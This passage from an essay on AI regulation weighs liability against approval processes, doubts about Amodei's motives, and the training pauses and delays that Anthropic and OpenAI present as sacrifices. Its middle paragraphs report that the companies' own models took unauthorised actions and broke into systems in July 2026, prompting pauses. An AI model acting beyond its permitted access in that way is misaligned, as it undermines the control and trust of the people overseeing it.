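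Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks prefers product liability to any approval process. The EU's strict liability rules for products start to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability works well when a faulty product injures a few people, because they can sue and the maker can pay. It is much weaker against the risk of extinction, because the damage could exceed the company's assets and there might be nobody left to bring a claim. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

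Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front.

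### What the companies have given up

The companies reply that they have made real sacrifices. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in July 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer.

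Those pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own models, so the companies may have had little choice. The delay Amodei announced in November is better evidence, because he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

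The delay is a sacrifice, but perhaps one that does little for safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One of them, Lifland, welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably a deal with China. A reputation for caution may also be worth money. Both companies were preparing to sell shares during the summer's pauses, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published his plan.

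The evidence supports a limited version of the charge against the companies. Their warnings of extinction got them meetings with prime ministers and influence over the proposals, and gave some of them a reputation for responsibility. Nobody has shown that they gave the warnings for these reasons, and Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Sacks's prediction also remains untested, because no law resembling Amodei's plan has passed. If one does, how it treats small developers, state laws and lawsuits will be better evidence than anyone's account of Amodei's motives.
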